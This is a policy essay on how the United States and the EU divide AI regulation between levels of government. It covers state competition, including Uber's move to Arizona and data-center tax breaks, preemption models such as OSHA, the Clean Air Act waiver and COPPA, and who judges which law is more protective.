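Self-driving cars are the closest case to AI in which a company did leave a state over its rules. In December 2016, Uber began offering rides in self-driving cars in San Francisco without the testing permit that California required. The permit cost $150 and required holders to report crashes and the times a human driver took over. Uber argued that it didn't need the permit because a person sat behind the wheel. When the state canceled the cars' registrations, Uber trucked them to Arizona. Governor Doug Ducey welcomed them "with open arms and wide open roads" and criticized California's regulation.

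On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and its human operator had been looking at a phone. The board also blamed Uber's poor safety culture and named the state's "insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing" as a contributing factor.

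IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that neither Arizona's committee on self-driving cars nor two state agencies had collected any safety information from the companies. Uber's test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents since September 2016 while driving themselves. Most were minor, but in one the operator had to take over to avoid a head-on collision.

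California's permit might not have prevented Herzberg's death. It would have given officials more information, but they would still have had to notice a problem and act on it. Uber also got a California permit in March 2017, three months after leaving, so the rule was not too expensive to follow.

The move fits the first step of a race, in which a company leaves a strict state and a lax one gains. But California kept its permit requirement, and about 50 companies held permits by the time of the crash. They wanted to be near their engineers and to test on San Francisco's difficult streets. A death can suddenly make a lax rule politically damaging, and Ducey suspended Uber's tests in Arizona about a week after the death there.

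### Tax breaks for data centers

States compete much more openly over data centers, mainly through taxes. More than 30 states exempt data centers from sales tax on equipment. The exemption is valuable because servers are expensive and companies replace them every few years. Virginia's was worth about $928 million in fiscal 2023. Texas raised its estimate of its exemption's yearly cost from $130 million to $1 billion within two years, according to the watchdog group Good Jobs First.

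It is hard to tell how many data centers these exemptions attract. In 2019 Virginia's legislative auditors estimated that 90% of the investment that received the state's exemption would not have happened without it. A review for Georgia's state auditors, by contrast, concluded that most of the investment there would have happened anyway. Both are rough estimates. A data center also needs land, power and fast connections, which a tax break doesn't provide.

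Georgia's politics suggest that fear of losing data centers keeps the exemptions in place. In 2024 the legislature voted to suspend the state's exemption for two years, but Governor Brian Kemp vetoed the bill, saying it would undermine investments companies had already planned.

In the Oates and Schwab model, this kind of competition is harmless until taxes fall below the cost of the public services a company uses. Suppose a data center needs $20 million a year in roads, fire protection and other services. Competing states would lower its taxes to $20 million and stop, because going further would cost residents more than they gained. If two states bid the taxes down to $5 million, the winner has to raise the other $15 million elsewhere, and the company may have built in one of them anyway.

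Nearly 500 local governments have banned or paused data centers, even as other governments compete to attract them with tax breaks. Revesz's prediction that undercharging companies leads to stricter rules may partly explain this, although the towns refusing data centers are not the governments that granted the tax breaks. A federal law on AI models would probably leave decisions about both tax breaks and data center bans to states and localities.

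### Threats to leave over AI bills

State officials often say that they want AI companies to invest in their states. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) examined reports from 18 state committees that had studied AI. Eleven named economic growth, including staying competitive in an AI economy, as an aim. California, for example, wanted companies "to locate and hire here in California." But 15 of the 18 named responsible governance as an aim, and the study could not determine which aims mattered most. A state can compete by training workers as well as by weakening rules.

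Utah and Texas let approved companies test AI products with temporary relief from some state requirements. These programs could help officials learn about a product before they regulate it, but they also make the state look like an easy place to do business.

In March 2025, Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed a major bill on high-risk AI systems partly because he thought it would discourage new businesses and jobs. The bill covered companies doing business in Virginia, so a company could not have escaped it just by moving its offices out of state. Officials may still worry that such a law makes the state look unfriendly to business.

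Opponents gave similar warnings in 2024 about SB 1047, a California bill on extreme AI risks. OpenAI argued that it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that the bill applied to companies doing business in California wherever they were based. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, but his main stated objection was that it covered only the largest models, whatever their use. He signed SB 53 a year later, and no leading developer has left the state because of it.

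Some critics of New York's RAISE Act warned in 2025 that developers might stop offering their best models in the state. Assemblymember Alex Bores, a sponsor, said developers would have no economic reason to give up such a large market. Governor Hochul weakened the act, but mostly by adopting California's wording, so fear of losing companies to laxer states is not the obvious explanation.

The nearest thing to a successful threat to leave a state involved a regulator's decision rather than a bill. In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if officials blocked the company's plan to change its corporate structure. OpenAI denied that it planned to leave. In October the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to oppose a revised plan and listed a promise to stay in California among the concessions he had won. OpenAI's chief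 executive, Sam Altman, said he had told Bonta that the company would not threaten to leave. Bonta evidently valued the company's presence, but it isn't clear that this changed his decision.

There seems to be no well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 in which a company's threat to leave a state changed an AI bill. But companies can make such threats privately, and legislators may weaken a bill before any company threatens to leave. Still, state law has not weakened overall, as the Illinois audit requirement and the spread of chatbot laws show.

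Companies that can't escape a law by moving have more reason to fight it politically. In August 2025, investors and executives including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political group called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. The group chose Bores as its first target that November. Revesz distinguishes this influence from a race to the bottom, because companies can use it even if they never move. They can also use it in Congress, so a federal rule would not remove it.

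## Ways to divide the work between governments

Congress has shared authority with the states over car exhaust, workplace safety and children's privacy, limiting state law without displacing all of it. It could adapt several of these arrangements to AI. Most of them require someone to judge whether one government's rule is good enough to substitute for another's, and their problems often arise from that judgment.

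### Preemption that waits for a federal rule

Under conditional preemption, state law stays in force until a federal rule meets criteria set by Congress. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 works roughly this way. States may regulate a workplace danger until the federal safety agency, OSHA, issues a standard on it. After that, a state may enforce its own rules on that danger only if OSHA has approved the state's program as "at least as effective." In *Gade v. National Solid Wastes Management Association* (1992), the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted Illinois's licensing rules for hazardous-waste workers because OSHA had issued training rules and had not approved an Illinois program.

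The main objection to the 2025 moratorium was that it would have suspended state laws with nothing to replace them. Congress could avoid that gap by, for example, leaving the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois in force until federally licensed auditors had examined every large developer once. Developers would then have a reason to help the federal system start quickly.

The weak point of this approach is the condition that triggers the displacement of state rules. An OSHA standard displaces them whether it is strict or lax. If Congress instead required the federal rule to reach a certain quality, someone would have to certify that it did. A president could then have an agency certify a weak rule to displace state AI laws, or delay a good one to keep them in force. Federal rules can also take a long time to issue. The Government Accountability Office found that OSHA standards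 issued between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years on average.

### California's waiver for vehicle emissions

The Clean Air Act bars states from setting their own emission limits for new cars, but California can ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to waive the ban. Congress made this exception in 1967 because California had severe smog and was already regulating exhaust. The EPA must grant the waiver unless California was arbitrary in judging its standards protective enough, doesn't need them to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions," or has set standards that conflict with certain federal requirements, such as giving carmakers enough time to comply. Since 1977, other states have been allowed to adopt standards identical to California's.

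Carmakers therefore face at most two sets of limits. A similar law for AI might bar states from regulating how companies train frontier models but let California apply to set stricter rules, which other states could adopt word for word. This would preserve some experimentation without allowing fifty different sets of rules.

The arrangement worked fairly well for decades. The EPA has granted California more than 100 waivers, according to Inside Climate News' *Court Stalls EPA Plan to Override California's Vehicle Pollution Standards*. But the agency refused one on greenhouse gases in 2008, then granted it the next year under a new president. It withdrew part of another waiver in 2019 and restored it in 2022, again under a new president.

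In 2025 Congress went further and revoked three waivers. One was for a rule requiring electric vehicles to make up 35% of new car sales in California in 2026, rising to 100% in 2035, according to Jones Day's *Active Battle Over the California Clean Air Act Waiver Continues* (2025). Congress used the Congressional Review Act, which lets it cancel recent agency rules with a simple majority in the Senate. An agency cannot reissue a canceled rule in substantially the same form unless Congress passes a new law allowing it. California and ten other states sued the day President Trump signed the resolutions, Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) reported. At a hearing in February 2026, the judge seemed open to dismissing at least some of their claims, according to Law360's *State of California et al v. United States of America et al*.

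The EPA then tried to open older waivers to revocation by Congress. In June 2026 it reclassified four of them as rules and sent them to Congress, according to the California Attorney General's Office. One dated from 2009 (Insurance Journal, *Judge Bars EPA Effort to Send California Vehicle Emissions Rules to Congress*, 2026). California sued, and in September Judge Beryl Howell temporarily blocked the EPA. She reasoned that waivers are "adjudicatory orders," meaning decisions on individual applications (quoted in Electrek). Her ruling does not restore the three waivers that Congress revoked in 2025.

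A waiver is reliable only if the federal government continues to honor it. This uncertainty is a serious problem for carmakers, who plan models years ahead, and it would also trouble an AI developer deciding whether to build a testing program that only California required.

### Federal rules that states enforce

Congress can write one national rule and let state attorneys general enforce it. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) requires websites and apps to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) writes the detailed rules. A state attorney general can sue a company for breaking them, in federal court and on behalf of the state's residents, after notifying the FTC, which may join the case. COPPA also overrides inconsistent state laws, so companies face largely one set of requirements, which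 any state can enforce.

In 2019 Google agreed to pay $170 million to settle claims that YouTube had collected children's data without parents' consent. The FTC and New York's attorney general brought the case together, and New York received $34 million of the money.

Having states enforce federal rules would suit AI products that one company sells everywhere. If Congress set a national safety rule for companion chatbots, Florida could enforce it for Floridians even when federal officials had other priorities. State officials would not need to write technical standards, but they would need staff who could prove a violation.

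But state enforcement cannot make up for a weak federal rule. COPPA would not have covered Sewell Setzer, the Florida boy whose mother sued Character Technologies, because he was 14. It also regulates data collection, not what a chatbot tells a child. And while an FTC case under COPPA is pending, states cannot bring a COPPA case against the same company over the same rule, so a suit the FTC pursues half-heartedly could delay them.

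### Preemption that expires

An expiration date forces Congress to reconsider a ban on state laws. A temporary ban also pauses a state's authority without permanently nullifying its existing laws, according to the Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank. Unless Congress provided otherwise, a state could start enforcing those laws again when the ban ended.

In 1996 Congress barred states from regulating several aspects of credit reporting until January 1, 2004. As the date approached, lenders wanted the ban extended and consumer groups wanted something in return. In December 2003 Congress made the ban permanent in a law that also gave Americans free yearly credit reports and new protections against identity theft. The deadline therefore helped consumers get federal protections, but it didn't return power to the states. Congress also made its temporary ban on internet access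 taxes permanent.

A temporary ban tends to last partly because companies build their operations around uniform rules, which gives them a strong reason to lobby for an extension. The end date is also hard to choose for AI, because a long ban could outlast the technology it was written for and a short one would give companies little certainty.

### State laws that accept federal compliance

A state can reduce duplication without waiting for Congress to preempt state law. California's SB 53 lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that developers may follow instead of the state's incident-reporting rule. According to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, the federal standard must be substantially equivalent or stricter and intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk, but it need not require developers to report anything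 to California.

A developer that wants to use the federal standard declares this to the office. It then complies with California's rule to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and breaks California law if it falls short. Even voluntary federal guidance could therefore become binding on a developer that chose it. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard no longer qualifies.

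Similarly, many state data-breach laws already treat a bank that follows federal guidance on notifying customers as complying with state law. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* calls such provisions in the AI laws a possible "safety valve," because they make a court less likely to find an implied conflict with a future federal law. They don't protect state laws that Congress expressly displaces.

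State officials also decide which federal standards count as equivalent. California's office may designate a federal standard but doesn't have to. Illinois's agency must designate any that qualify, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but the state's conditions are harder to meet. A federal rule with a 15-day reporting deadline could satisfy California but probably not New York or Illinois, which require reports within 72 hours. Developers would get a single reporting rule only if the federal rule matched the strictest state's.

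### The case for narrow preemption

In *AI Federalism* (2025), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argues that Congress should divide authority over AI gradually, displacing narrow categories of state law after seeing their effects. His evidence is mainly historical. Cities first regulated electric power, and states took over much of the work starting in 1907. In 1935, after courts had struck down state rules on power sold across state lines, Congress gave a federal agency authority over interstate wholesale sales and left retail sales to the states.

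Nobody could have planned that division in the 1880s, when a power plant could serve only customers within a few miles. Bullock points out that if Congress had banned state electricity laws early on, the federal government would have had to license electricians and decide which towns should bury their power lines. He makes four suggestions for AI:

- Preemption should cover the same ground as the federal policy that comes with it. If Congress protects whistleblowers at frontier developers, it can displace state laws on that subject, but it should not use the same bill to displace state laws on self-driving cars.
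- Congress should displace only fairly narrow kinds of law that it understands.
- If Congress wants no government to regulate a subject, it should decide that specifically, as it did with airline fares, and not promise to write federal rules later.
- Preemption should leave room for revision. Bullock suggests two years, noting that three years before he wrote, the public had never used ChatGPT.

The historical evidence is weaker than he suggests. Congress has always moved gradually, but that doesn't show that a faster approach would fail, especially with a technology spreading much faster than electricity did. His point about information is stronger, because Congress can't sensibly divide responsibility for problems it can't yet foresee.

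Bullock discusses a proposal by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, to create federal transparency rules slightly stronger than the states' and, for three years, preempt state laws on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure and "mental health." Bullock praises Ball for naming specific categories but considers "mental health" much too broad. The proposal also fits poorly with Bullock's own advice to match preemption to federal policy, because transparency rules for frontier developers would not address rent-setting software. Bullock takes no position on whether the proposal is a good deal.

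The FRONTIER Act follows much of this advice by limiting preemption largely to subjects it also regulates, but it has no expiration date. Bullock's approach would require Congress to revisit AI every few years. Congress may not manage that, since it has not passed a general AI law so far. If it did not revisit the issue in time, preemption would lapse, which would benefit the states more than the companies.

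### Hung's three models

Hung also wants states to keep a role, because AI systems are often built for a global market but cause harm locally. He notes that a facial recognition tool might face different legal expectations in Boston and in Phoenix. He proposes three models that Congress could use instead of banning state laws.

In the first, federal law would set minimum standards for accountability, nondiscrimination and explaining decisions, and states could add to them. Hung calls this conditional preemption, but it is a federal floor. He compares it to the part of the Clean Air Act under which states write their own plans to meet national air-quality standards and may go beyond them.

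The second option borrows from Medicaid, the health insurance program for people with low incomes, which states run under federal conditions. The federal government can waive some of those conditions so that a state can test a different approach. For AI, the National Institute of Standards and Technology could write technical standards, and states could get permission to try new safeguards, for example against biased hiring tools. The results would inform national policy. One risk, judging by Medicaid, is that permission would depend on who is president. The first Trump administration let several states require some Medicaid recipients to work, and the Biden administration withdrew those approvals.

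The third model relies on persuasion. A federal agency would publish benchmarks for AI systems, and states that adopted them could receive federal money or other advantages. Highway safety policy has worked partly this way. Hung expects states to converge without becoming identical, but a state could ignore the benchmarks. Republicans have already tried to use broadband money to discourage state AI laws, so a later Congress could use this model's incentives to discourage such laws rather than support them.

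Hung also argues that courts would be skeptical of a federal ban that blocked state law without replacing it. That is probably overstated, since the Supreme Court accepted the airline law. His practical reasons are more convincing: state rules let officials respond to local conditions, and federal agencies can learn from those rules.

### How the European Union divides the work

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies to all 27 member countries. Members generally may not add their own restrictions on the AI systems it covers, so it is mostly a ceiling. A few savings clauses allow stricter national rules, for instance to give workers more protection when employers use AI or to limit police use of facial recognition more tightly.

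The EU's AI Act divides enforcement between the European Commission, which is the EU's executive, and national authorities. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, including hiring tools. By August 2, 2025, each member country had to name at least one authority to police products on the market and at least one to oversee the organizations that certify them.

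Most EU members were late in preparing to carry out the AI Act. A week before the deadline, 13 had announced no authorities and 21 had not submitted a law to carry out the act (Pinto, 2025, *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*). Some of the other 14 had only drafts or unofficial plans. In September, Ireland's government said the country was one of the few that were fully ready (Kroet, 2025, *Ireland appoints 15 authorities to check on businesses’ AI Act compliance*).

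According to a tracker run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, only nine of the 27 members had named both kinds of authority by June 17, 2026. Another 12 had partly done so, and six had named neither. The laws in three of the nine (Finland, Italy and Slovenia) took effect after the deadline, so at most six members met it in full.

In June 2026 the European Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to amend the EU's AI Act, according to the Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready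 on time.

The amendment also gave the Commission's AI Office sole authority over most AI systems built on a general-purpose model, if the same company or corporate group made both, and over AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still oversee some sensitive areas, such as AI used by the police. They can ask the AI Office to act against a company it supervises, and the Office must say within four months whether it will, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75*.

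Suppose ChatGPT broke the act's rules in Ireland. The Irish authority would have to ask the AI Office to act, because OpenAI makes both the model and the chatbot. If an Irish retailer misused a hiring tool that it had bought from another company, the Irish authority could act itself. This division depends partly on which company built the system, so it avoids some of the arguments about the line between development and use that the American proposals could cause. But people harmed by the most popular chatbots have to rely on the AI Office in Brussels.

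The EU also lets national authorities consult a panel of up to 60 independent experts chosen by the Commission, though they may have to pay for the advice. New York City could have benefited from similar help when it reviewed employers' bias audits.

Congress could copy the panel but not the whole system. The EU can require its members to enforce its laws, but in *Printz v. United States* (1997) the Supreme Court held that Congress could not make local police run federal background checks on gun buyers. Congress could invite states to enforce a federal AI law, as COPPA does, or pay them to do it. If some states declined, a federal agency would have to enforce the law there.

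### Who decides which law is more protective

Representative Trahan proposed a federal floor that would override weaker state laws. Such a floor requires some way to compare laws that take different approaches. Existing laws differ widely in who they assign to make similar comparisons.

| Law | What it compares | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| Federal health privacy rules (HIPAA) | Whether a conflicting state rule is "more stringent" | Usually the company, then a court if someone sues |
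| Occupational Safety and Health Act | Whether a state program is "at least as effective" | OSHA |
| Clean Air Act waiver | Whether California's standards are as protective "in the aggregate" | California, with limited review by the EPA |
| California's SB 53 | Whether a federal reporting standard is equivalent or stricter | A California agency |
| EU AI Act, as amended | Whether another EU law gives equivalent protection | The European Commission |

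The health privacy rules reduce disagreement by defining "more stringent." A state rule generally qualifies if, for example, it allows fewer disclosures of a patient's records or gives the patient greater access to them. Congress could write a similar definition for AI that counts a state law as more protective if it covers more developers or sets a shorter reporting deadline. That would settle cases where two laws do the same thing to different degrees.

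It would not settle cases in which a safeguard helps some people and harms others. Suppose federal law requires a chatbot to direct suicidal teenagers to a crisis line, and a state also requires it to alert their parents. The alerts get help to 80 more teenagers, but others stop confiding in the chatbot, including some who would have called the crisis line. The state's rule protects more people than the federal rule alone if 50 teenagers lose help this way, but fewer if 100 do. A judge can't tell how many lose help by reading the two laws.

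Car emissions involve similar trade-offs. In 1977 Congress let California compare its standards with the federal ones as a whole, so it could accept a looser limit on carbon monoxide in return for a stricter one on nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. Regulators can measure both pollutants, but nobody has yet measured how much harm most AI laws prevent.

Congress could avoid many of these comparisons by letting both laws apply. A developer can complete a federal audit and also report incidents within New York's 72-hour deadline without anyone having to rank the two duties. A weaker state law would do little harm alongside a federal minimum beyond the cost of complying twice, though companies would object to the duplication. A comparison is necessary only when a company wants to follow the state's rule instead of the federal one, or when the state's rule might undermine the federal one,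 as the parental alerts could.

For the remaining disputes, each possible judge has a drawback. Courts are independent but slow, and those in different regions may disagree. They would also need clearer instructions than some federal proposals have offered. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* points out that "undue burden," the White House's test for state AI laws, has no established meaning in preemption law and, unlike the constitutional test it resembles, doesn't weigh a law's benefits. "More protective" could cause similar trouble if Congress left it undefined. A federal agency would have more technical knowledge, but the EPA's record shows that an agency's answer can change with the president. A state agency would probably favor its own state's law.

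It also matters which law applies while a federal decision is pending. California can't enforce a new emission standard until the EPA grants a waiver, so a hostile agency can block the standard by doing nothing. Congress could instead let a state AI law stand until a federal agency showed, with evidence a court could review, that the law made people less safe. A hostile agency would then have to act and defend its reasons. But if the state had made a mistake, its residents would have to live with the law until the case ended, and so would people elsewhere if companies had changed their products for everyone.
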